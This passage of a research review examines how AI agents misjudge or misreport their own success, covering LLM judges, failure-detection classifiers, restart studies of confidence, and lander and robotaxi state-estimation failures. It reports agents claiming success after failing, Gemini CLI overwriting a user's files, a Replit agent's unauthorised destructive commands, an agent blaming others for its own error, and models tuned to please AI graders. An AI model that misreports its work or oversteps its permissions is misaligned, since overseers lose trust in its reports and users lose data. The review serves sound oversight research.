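The judges appear to have relied on the same confident language that misleads customers. Advani compared their scores for false successes with their scores for *honest failures*, in which the agent admits that it couldn't finish. An accurate judge would have rated both kinds of conversation as incomplete. Three judges examined in detail were good at detecting failures that the agent had disclosed, but they rated conversations with completion language 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with an admission of failure.

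Simple classifiers did better. One counted words and word pairs in the conversation, gave more weight to the distinctive ones, and combined the counts in a linear formula fitted to past outcomes. Its AUROC was 0.85 on tasks absent from its training data. A version with decision trees scored 0.83, as did a neural network with 184 million parameters.

Unlike the judges, the classifiers had thousands of conversations labelled with their true outcomes to learn from. They could learn which phrases and tool responses accompany false success in these tasks, even if the same phrases sound reassuring in general. In a test where the same tasks could appear in training, removing the closing message lowered a classifier's AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.92, so the rest of the conversation also contained the signal.

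The classifiers also transferred fairly poorly between settings. A classifier trained on the airline tasks and tested on the shop tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the linear classifier recovered to 0.79 to 0.83. Rewriting honest failures in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases.

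Advani's recall figures are a poor basis for comparing the classifier with the best judge, because the two samples seem to contain very different shares of false successes. Advani reports that when each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. But the precision figures, 50% and 58%, imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's conversations and nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge would catch less than a quarter of the false successes if it flagged a tenth of the judge's sample. The AUROCs don't depend on this mix, so they are the better comparison.

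In the other comparison, on AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. All the runs in this test had failed, so a perfect judge of completion would rate every one a failure and score about 0.5. The judge's low score therefore isn't evidence that it can't recognize failure. The classifier had learned to distinguish runs in which the agent wrote "success" from runs in which it wrote "fail", which an overseer could read from the database field.

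### When later steps build on a false report

A false report can also mislead the agent that produced it. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) used language models to plan actions such as moving, grabbing and placing for a simulated household robot. When the model ended a task, it recorded whether the task had succeeded, and it could search these records in later attempts. The researchers compared each record with the true positions of the objects.

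All four models did well at putting three objects on a shelf. Swapping two objects was harder, because the robot could hold only one at a time and had to put the other somewhere in between:

| Model | Attempts at the swap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |

Shaji and colleagues made a *confusion matrix* for each model, a table that compares reported outcomes with actual ones. DeepSeek reported success in every trial, but for the swap it had about 231 successes and 75 failures. GPT-4.1 and Qwen also substantially overestimated their performance. Claude never failed, so its results can't show whether it would have reported a failure correctly. The researchers ran DeepSeek and Qwen in heavily compressed versions, which may have made them less reliable.

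The false records were then stored in the robot's memory. With more memories, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, but Qwen became slightly worse at the swap. Shaji and colleagues think failed attempts stored as successes could be the reason, though they didn't test this by correcting the records. In some trials, the model also treated the swap as already done and refused to begin, even after ten requests.

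Building on a false success can do more damage within a single run. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, had destroyed his files. The account below is his, as summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* and on the news site Slashdot:

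1. Gupta asked the agent to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder.
2. The agent issued a command to create the folder, and the command failed.
3. The agent carried on as if the folder existed and issued a series of commands to move the files there.
4. The moves overwrote all but one of the files.
5. Gupta couldn't find the folder. After several unsuccessful searches, the agent output an admission that the files were gone, which included the words "I have failed you completely and catastrophically."
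6. Attempts to restore the files failed.

The failed command in step 2 did no harm by itself, and the agent could have tried again. The moves were dangerous because, if a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command may give the file the folder's intended name. The next file then gets the same name and replaces it. On this reading, the first overwrite made full success impossible, and the detection lag lasted from then until the searches found nothing. Checking that the folder existed at any point before the moves would have prevented the loss.

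The database links this case to another from the same month, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly ran unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze and lost production data. Neither record includes the agent's stated confidence. The two cases show how much damage an unnoticed error can do, but not how often agents make one.

### Models from late 2026

Newer models still sometimes misread their own failures. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly (*We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they may produce, so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

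Here the agent did report that something had gone wrong, but it blamed the models under test instead of its own set-up. An overseer who trusted that explanation might have drawn false conclusions about the models and left the budget unchanged.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Both evaluations grade the quality of the work, so neither gives a rate of false success comparable to those in the earlier studies. For the newest models, there is better evidence that self-assessment can fail than there is about how often it fails.

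### Failure to notice and knowing misreport

An agent that falsely reports success may have failed to detect that the task went wrong, or it may have detected the failure and reported success anyway. Better checks could help in the first case, but in the second the agent may need different incentives, and an overseer also has reason to doubt its answers to further questions.

These studies compare an agent's report with what happened, so they can show that the report is false but not which of the two explanations is right. A high estimate for a broken patch is consistent with either explanation. Even when an agent's stated estimates distinguish poorly between success and failure, its network may contain better information. In the robot experiments, detectors that read a network's internal activity often found signs of failure while the robot carried on without responding to it.

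Some details support the explanation that the agents did not notice they had failed. In the OpenLibrary example, the same model found the flaw in the same files once the prompt told it to look, which suggests that the ordinary review had never examined that part of the code. Advani read the written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success among the customer-service agents. In that reasoning, the model argued that the requested action should have worked and did not check whether it had. However, written reasoning is itself an output and may leave out some of what influenced the final message.

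Training could produce false reports of success whether or not the agent has registered a failure, so such reports don't settle whether it knew. If developers reward agents using judges that accept confident final reports at face value, they reinforce those reports even when the agent has failed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the behaviour we would expect from such training.

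To show that an agent knowingly misreported a failure, researchers would need evidence that it recognized the failure before it reported success. An error message in the transcript isn't enough, because an agent can misinterpret it, as Gemini CLI reportedly did with the failed command. A stronger case would be a run in which the agent correctly writes in its working notes that the refund did not go through, makes no further attempt, and then tells the customer that the refund succeeded.

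## When during a task does a language-model agent's confidence start to carry information?

Suppose an agent puts its chance of success at 80% halfway through a run and then fails. The run may already have been lost, or the chance may really have been 80% until a later mistake. We can't tell which from the final result without knowing the agent's real chance at the halfway point. In October 2026, Shen and colleagues measured such chances by restarting coding agents many times from the middle of their own failed runs.

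### Restarting an agent partway through a run

The *prefix value* is the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from what it has done so far:

V(hₜ) = Pr[ Y = 1 | hₜ, π, B − t ]

Here hₜ is the history of actions and environment responses up to step t. Y is 1 if the run succeeds, π is the agent's policy, and B − t is the number of steps left in its budget. V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and, in a failed run, ends at zero.

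An agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software projects. It tried each task eight times, with up to 100 steps per attempt. A failed run is informative only if the agent could have succeeded, so Shen and colleagues chose failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts.

To restart a run from step t, they reran its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and dropped the run if any output differed from the record. The agent then continued with new random choices. They began with eight restarts at each checkpoint and added more where the success rate fell most. The 47 runs in the study took 15,576 restarts, an average of 331 each.

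An agent's chance of success can fall suddenly or gradually. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and *erosion* otherwise. The table shows an example of each, with invented numbers.

| | Start | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Step 40 | Largest drop as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 83% |
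| Erosion | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 25% |

Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting library. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before that step and in none of 32 restarts from after it.

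The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop. To certify it, the researchers ran 24 restarts from a candidate step and required all of them to fail. They then searched backwards for the earliest step that met this test.

Some of the drop in the agent's chance of success comes from having fewer steps left. In 31% of the restarts, the agent ran out of steps. When the researchers reran ten of the curves with the full step budget, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in six of them and moved later in the other four.

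These curves don't identify dead ends. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a more direct test for them, which replays part of a coding run, applies a known correct repair and reruns the tests. The result depends heavily on whether the repair must fit the altered code exactly as written.

A model's chance of success can collapse partway through mathematics problems as well as coding tasks. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) restarted a small model 16 times from each of ten points in its failed attempts at competition mathematics problems. In the plotted attempts, the success rate was high from the early points, then fell sharply and stayed low.

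### What judges found in the transcripts

Developers usually look for the cause of a failure by asking a person or another model to read the transcript. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs to four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each to mark the first mistake. The 188 answers compare with the measured curves as follows:

| Judge's answer | Number |
|---|---|
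| No mistake | 26 |
| A step before the largest drop | 67 |
| The largest drop | 7 |
| A later step, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| A step after the point of no return | 43 |

The count of seven correct answers understates how well the judges did. In simulations, the restart method itself found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time, and in a case of erosion no single step matters much. The 43 late answers, about a quarter of the 162 that named a step, are firmer evidence because the estimate of the point of no return has a known error rate.

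The researchers also measured the success rate before and after 95 of the steps that the judges had marked. The rate did not fall at 64 of them. With 16 restarts on each side, the sampling error can be as large as 0.18, so some of those 64 steps may still have lowered the agent's chance of success.

This study tested outside judges who read finished transcripts. The agent was never asked for its own confidence, so the results can't show whether that confidence fell at the right time.

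A good estimate of an agent's chance of success could help it succeed more often by showing when to restart. The researchers identified the first step at which a fresh attempt, limited to the remaining steps, had a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting wherever a judge saw a mistake would lower the rate by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the two newest judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

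The 0.57 figure is based on the assumption that the overseer never restarts a run that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts from the chosen steps, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued without a restart. An overseer couldn't use this method live, because finding each restart point took hundreds of extra runs.

### Errors that stay hidden

People who annotated a larger set of failures also placed the decisive error early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,184 failed runs by agents working in a command line. The median run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at step 7, recovery stopped being possible at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared at about step 16.

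In one run, an agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to the wrong folder, where it built an entire website. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project. Until then, everything on the screen was consistent with a high estimate of success, although a simple check of the current folder would have exposed the mistake.

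Zhao and colleagues judged the point of no recovery by reading runs that they knew had failed. They didn't restart those runs, some of which might have succeeded on another try. Their agents used models from 2025, which are well behind current ones.

They then gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the beginning of each run and asked whether recovery was still possible. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the lost runs, and its median lead time was zero. Watching for visible errors is a poor substitute for such a monitor, because agents often recover from them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered, on average, from 72% of their errors in successful runs and 38% in failed ones.

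### Confidence in web research

The clearest evidence on when an agent's confidence becomes informative comes from web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. The models reported their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

Halfway through a task, the agent's stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of no more than 0.60. The AUROC was still below 0.70 when the task was 90% complete, then rose to 0.85 at the last step. Measures based on the probabilities of the model's words followed a similar pattern but did worse, and combining them with stated confidence didn't help.

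Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Over its first four searches, the agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues. The fourth search led to the right man, and the agent's confidence then rose to 95%. An overseer who stopped the agent when its confidence was lowest would have stopped it at the search that found the answer.

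On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. For one model, the researchers compared confidence just before the last switch with confidence five steps after it:

| Questions | AUROC just before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 0.539 | 0.821 |
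| Easy | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Since the rise appears at every level of difficulty, a mix of easy and hard questions can't fully explain it. But five steps later, the agent is also closer to the end and may already have found the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of settling on a path. An overseer can't tell that a switch was the last one until the run is over.

Another possible explanation is that confidence reflects commitment. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in 14 of 16 comparisons, a reasoning model's stated confidence was more closely related to whether it later stood by its answer than to whether the answer was right. If confidence reflected only commitment, it should also rise when an agent settles on a wrong answer. In web research, final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in successful runs and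 6 points below it in failed ones. But some failed runs may have ended with the agent still undecided, so commitment could explain part of the gap.

These results suggest that self-assessment has some value. An agent whose final confidence has an AUROC of 0.85 has useful information about its answer, even if it is overconfident. Halfway through, this agent's average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs went on to succeed. By the end, its average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still too high.

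Confidence that is informative only at the end of a task can be enough when a failed attempt leaves nothing to repair, as with a web search. Agents that finished and then started again if their final confidence was low answered more questions correctly, for a similar number of steps, than agents that paused to reflect whenever their confidence dipped. In the Gemini CLI case, where an agent reportedly overwrote a user's files, an accurate estimate at the last step would have come too late to prevent the damage.

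### How good could a halfway estimate be?

An agent can have a low AUROC halfway through a task even if it has missed nothing. Suppose that half of all runs have a 70% chance of success at that point and the other half have a 30% chance. An agent that knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.70, because some promising runs would still fail and some poor ones would succeed. Nobody has measured prefix values for web research, so we don't know the highest AUROC an agent could have reached.

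Li and colleagues' data suggest that the early parts of one agent's BrowseComp runs contained information about the outcome that the agent's stated confidence didn't reflect. They had a second model read the unfinished runs and look for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the second model's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's confidence. The agent's confidence did better only at the end, with 0.933 against 0.806.

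The wording of the question may partly explain the late jump. In the main prompt, the researchers asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. They also tried two prompts about the final answer on one model and saw the same jump, but both were about whether the *current path* would lead to the right answer. An agent that expects to change direction could correctly give a low number and still have a good chance of success.

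### Confidence that grows during coding

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured something closer to the prefix value. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the agent how likely it was to fix the bug with the calls it had left.

All the models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

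For the Sonnet models, the AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence grew faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so the gap in confidence opened and then closed. For most of the OpenAI models, confidence separated successes from failures better as the task went on. But only four of the ten models showed significantly better separation after submitting their work than after the first step.

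In Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment, by contrast, confidence fell during the work. But they took the estimates from a separate copy of the model, using a prompt about signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent and didn't use such a prompt. The direction of the trend may therefore depend on whether the working agent or a separate copy makes the estimate, and on how the researchers ask for it.

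Newer models are still overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. Their predictions exceeded their true success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points.

### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues suggest that confidence becomes informative earlier when actions have lasting effects. A search agent can drop a bad idea without consequence, but a coding agent's file changes persist, so its early steps should better predict the result. The team tested three of its models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence at four points in the run.

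| Model and task | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, web research | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, command line | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, web research | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, command line | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7, web research | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| GLM-4.7, command line | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

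The agents also changed direction less often on the command line, an average of 2.1 times per run. Both findings fit the explanation, but the command-line scores were already fairly high a fifth of the way through and rose little until the end, so the agents may simply have recognised which tasks were hard.

That effect can be large. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tested a small model on household tasks in a text game. Over the first three steps, the model's confidence ranked whole tasks with an AUROC of 0.825, but it separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.606. Nobody has split the command-line scores this way. The Sonnet models' results also suggest that irreversible work does not always make confidence more informative.

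Feedback probably explains more about when an agent's confidence becomes informative. In the text game, the untrained model gave all 64 tasks a 50% chance of success before it saw any response to its actions. A web-research agent that has found a candidate can check that person against each clue in the question. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who could not run tests, did little better than chance.

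An agent must also use the feedback it gets. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one of these signals in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

Even direct feedback about past results has a limited effect. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. The models saw the result of every job they accepted. Each model had a 50% chance of being able to do each job, yet after eight jobs every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. Some Claude models learned to turn down more work and earned more, but they became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do.

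*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested five models on customer service and other tasks that require several tools. The model's assessment of its own run, made at the final action, was the best low-compute signal in most cases, but no method was reliable for every model and task.

### Confidence against the measured chance of success

No study appears to have compared an agent's stated confidence at each step with its chance of success, measured by restarting from that step. Barkan and colleagues recorded confidence without restarts, and Shen and colleagues ran restarts on the same benchmark without recording confidence. Combining the two measurements would show the detection lag directly, because an agent that said 80% when its chance really was 80% would no longer be counted as wrong if the run failed.

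Such a plot would need many restarts. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight restarts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and an estimate from 32 still has one of about 9. The researchers would also have to question a copy of the agent, since answering could change what the original does next.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* defines ideal confidence as the probability of success given the history so far. It scores each estimate against the outcome of that single run, which takes much less computation than estimating the probability directly but can't distinguish a wrong estimate from bad luck.

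An estimate taken from a model's internal activity is also worth plotting alongside its stated confidence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B that seems to track whether the model's current approach is working. On mathematics problems, this signal dropped just before the model changed course with a word such as "Wait". When the researchers artificially raised the signal, the model changed course less often and was more likely to call its answer correct.

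The signal can also rise for reasons unrelated to success. After training that rewarded the model for choosing a particular word, the signal was higher when it used that word. Asking the model to use the word in variable names then led it to write fewer explanatory comments in its code, an effect that artificially raising the signal had also produced. Jiang and colleagues compared the signal with stated confidence, changes of course and the correctness of code, but not with the success rate of restarted runs. The signal's drops before a change of course could therefore reflect either a real fall in the chance of success or only momentary doubt.

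## What happened when landers and cars acted on a wrong estimate of their own situation?

Spacecraft and driverless cars also act on internal estimates, but usually of physical facts rather than future success. These *state estimates* are running calculations of things like altitude, position, orientation or the type of a collision, and fixed rules turn them into actions. The machines in this section had no learned value function, so their accidents can't show how often one goes wrong. They are still useful comparisons because an internal estimate determined whether each machine should stop, and nothing overrode it in time. Investigators could also compare the estimate with recorded sensor data, which often revealed evidence that the software had but didn't use.

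### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. After slowing under a parachute, it was supposed to drop the parachute and brake with thrusters for about 30 seconds. A gyroscope unit measured how fast the lander was turning, and the software added up these rates to calculate which way the lander was pointing.

*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the official inquiry, gives the times of the main events. In the table, time zero is the command to open the parachute.

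| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 1 s | The lander swings faster than the gyroscope can measure, and the calculated orientation ends up wrong by about 165 degrees |
| 40 s | The front heat shield drops away as planned |
| 56 s | The radar switches on and measures correct distances to the ground |
| 83 s | After more than five seconds of failed consistency checks, the software starts using the radar anyway |
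| 86 s | The software releases the parachute |
| 88 s | The thrusters start |
| 91 s | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 125 s | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar distance by the cosine of the lander's angle from the vertical. The lander was hanging almost straight down, so the cosine should have been close to 1. An error of 165 degrees in the estimated angle made it about −0.97. With that cosine, a distance of 3.7 km along a single radar beam would give an altitude of −3.6 km.

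The rule for stopping the thrusters made this worse. They were to stop once the lander's energy, calculated from its altitude and speed, fell below a threshold. On Mars, an altitude of −3.6 km corresponds to about −13,000 joules per kilogram, and even Schiaparelli's speed at impact would add only about 11,000. The total was therefore negative, and the thrusters ran for the minimum three seconds. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the computer then activated its ground systems.

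The consistency check correctly detected a conflict between the radar and the estimate, but the designers had assumed that a faulty radar would cause any such conflict. Since the lander couldn't land without radar, they had programmed the software to use it after a time limit. The software never checked whether the estimated orientation was wrong. The radar echoes were evidence against that orientation, because a lander pointing upwards would not have received them.

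About a second after the parachute command, Schiaparelli could no longer land safely with the software it had. The inquiry board thought that the equipment on board could potentially still have achieved a landing, for example by using the radar to work out the lander's tilt.

The original error built up while a warning flag was on, because the software then assumed that the lander was turning at the highest rate the gyroscope could measure, when it was swinging back and forth. The engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. If the maximum rate were 150 degrees per second, a 15-millisecond flag would add about 2 degrees of error, and an error of 165 degrees would take just over a second to build up. The board concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag. Nobody had tested after delivery how the unit behaved beyond its limit, and the parachute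 simulations had predicted much gentler swings than NASA's more detailed model did.

The board made 16 recommendations, half of them specifically for the next ExoMars mission. They included checks that the estimated altitude is never negative and doesn't drop from 3.7 km to below zero in a second, and backup modes for landing with degraded data. The board also asked for worst-case analysis alongside random simulations, which are only as reliable as the models they use. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the recommendations largely matched improvements ESA and its contractors were already planning.

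### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

In April 2023 the private Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) describes what went wrong:

1. The lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and its altitude reading rose sharply because the ground below had dropped away.
2. The reading differed from the estimated altitude by more than the software allowed.
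3. The software classified the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on.
4. The lander finished braking as planned, upright and moving at less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface.
5. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

With the sensor blocked, the computer relied on the altitude expected at that point in the mission, according to *Space.com*'s *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*. The lander was still under control when this estimate reached zero, so a corrected altitude might have saved it if enough fuel remained. It then kept descending, which was also evidence that the estimate was wrong.

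ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, adds that the company had tested extensively for an earlier site on a plain and chose the crater only about a month before launch. After the crash, ispace said it would revise the software and simulate a wider range of landing conditions.

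### How a too-certain estimate shuts out its own correction

Many navigation systems use a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that predicts each sensor reading, compares it with the actual one and adjusts the state estimate. The filter can first test whether the reading is plausible, a step known as *gating*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the standard test, which for a single reading amounts to calculating

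d = |z − ẑ| / √(P + R)

Here z is the reading and ẑ is the prediction. P is the estimated variance of the filter's prediction errors, and R is the estimated variance of the sensor errors, so the square root is the total expected error. The filter discards the reading if d is above a threshold. If the errors are normally distributed and P and R are correct, a threshold of 2.58 keeps 99% of valid readings.

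Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lander's predicted altitude is 2 km and its total expected error is 50 m. It crosses a crater rim, and the sensor correctly reads 5 km. The 3 km gap is 60 times the expected error, so the filter discards the reading. A faulty sensor would be by far the better explanation if the expected error were right, but the filter calculated that error without allowing for a 3 km cliff.

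The table shows the same prediction and reading with different expected errors.

| Total expected error | Gap divided by expected error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 60 | rejected |
| 500 m | 6 | rejected |
| 1,200 m | 2.5 | accepted |

A filter's expected error normally grows while it has no accepted readings, so it may eventually accept the sensor again. How long this takes depends on which errors its developers allowed for. Suppose the lander's 50 m combines 40 m for the prediction and 30 m for the sensor (40² + 30² = 50²), and the gap stays at 3 km. A filter that allows for a constant unknown speed error of 1 metre per second accepts the reading after about 19 minutes. One that allows only for independent random errors of 5 m every second takes about 15 hours. Hakuto-R's software had blocked the altitude data altogether, so waiting could not have helped.

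Forcing the filter to accept one correct reading would not be enough to fix the estimate either. A Kalman filter moves its estimate by the fraction P/(P + R) of the gap between the estimate and the reading. Here that fraction is 0.64, so the estimated altitude rises from 2 km to 3.92 km. The filter also lowers its expected error from 40 m to 24 m. The next correct reading of 5 km is then 28 times the total expected error away from the estimate, and the filter rejects it.

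Rejecting readings can also make a filter too certain in the first place. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that accepted readings are closer to the filter's predictions, on average, than valid readings as a whole, because the test removes the largest gaps. With a threshold meant to keep 95% of valid readings of a single quantity, the paper's formula gives a typical gap among accepted readings that is 13% smaller than the true figure. If developers repeatedly reset the total expected error to match the accepted readings, it settles about 31% too low, and the filter rejects about 18% of valid readings instead of 5%.

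This happens even if every sensor works perfectly. Or's remedy is to correct the statistics for the known effect of the test before using them to tune the filter. In a simulated tracking task, the corrected method's estimate stayed close to the true sensor error, while the ordinary method's did not.

### Why navigation software rejects readings

The filter on Hakuto-R was meant to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed, and such failures do happen. In June 2025 ispace's second lander, Resilience, also crashed on the Moon, and ispace (2025) traced the crash to the hardware of its laser rangefinder. The rangefinder's performance had probably deteriorated in flight or been lower than expected from the start. Valid readings arrived late, so the lander could not slow down enough.

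SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that ispace believed its software fixes from the first mission had worked. But the flight had so few valid readings that it was a limited test of how the new software would treat a correct reading that contradicted its estimate. In response to the failure, ispace reconsidered its choice of landing sensors, expanded its tests and set up a review group with outside experts. It expected the sensor and testing work to raise the cost of its next two missions by up to 1.5 billion yen.

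Rejection also helps keep the filter's approximations valid. Spacecraft often use an *extended* Kalman filter, which approximates curved relationships with straight lines, and a very large correction can take it beyond the range where this works. For this reason, the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) calls the rejection test essential for these filters. It also reports that NASA used the filters on dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era and well over a hundred Space Shuttle flights, and never attributed a failure to one.

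The handbook recommends a switch for each type of measurement that can apply the test, ignore the sensor or force the filter to use its readings. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020), a short bulletin, also recommends a way to reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. In the invented example, resetting the uncertainty to 3 km would make the filter accept the 5 km reading and move its estimate almost all the way there.

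Someone still has to decide when to use these controls. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody could have stepped in during Schiaparelli's six-minute descent.

A filter can instead limit the influence of a suspicious reading without discarding it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes a filter that does this for some measurements. Once the gap passes a limit, the filter increases the assumed sensor variance (R in the formula above) in proportion to the square of the gap. Applied to the invented lander, this rule would let the first 5 km reading move the estimate by only about 10 m. If the filter's own uncertainty stayed at 40 m, roughly 150 such readings would close the gap. A single bad reading would do little harm, but a sensor that was wrong every time would eventually pull the estimate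 to its wrong value. The filter still rejects other measurements outright, using a tight threshold that its designers chose by trial and error in simulations.

Schiaparelli's software used sensor readings that conflicted with its estimate, while Hakuto-R's rejected them. The sensor was right both times, so neither always using conflicting readings nor always rejecting them is safe. Neither design team had prepared for the estimate to be wrong, though both had prepared for a faulty sensor.

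### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next few seconds from an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software classifies the frontal impact, at 18.6 mph, as a side impact |
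| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts pulling over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The car responds to the wheel slip by starting to slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

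The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone as far as 100 feet. The slip detector could end the manoeuvre, even though the software never recognised that someone was under the car, because it did not rely on the software's classification of the collision.

The classification depended on what the car had been tracking just before the impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, the engineering firm that examined the crash, found that the car had accurately detected and tracked the pedestrian. But according to Koopman, who relied on Exponent's own timings, the car lost track of her two seconds before hitting her and then identified her only intermittently. At impact, the car's own body partly hid her from its laser sensors.

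After the impact, a side camera also showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify them. A separate location error contributed to the decision to move. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the car didn't recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

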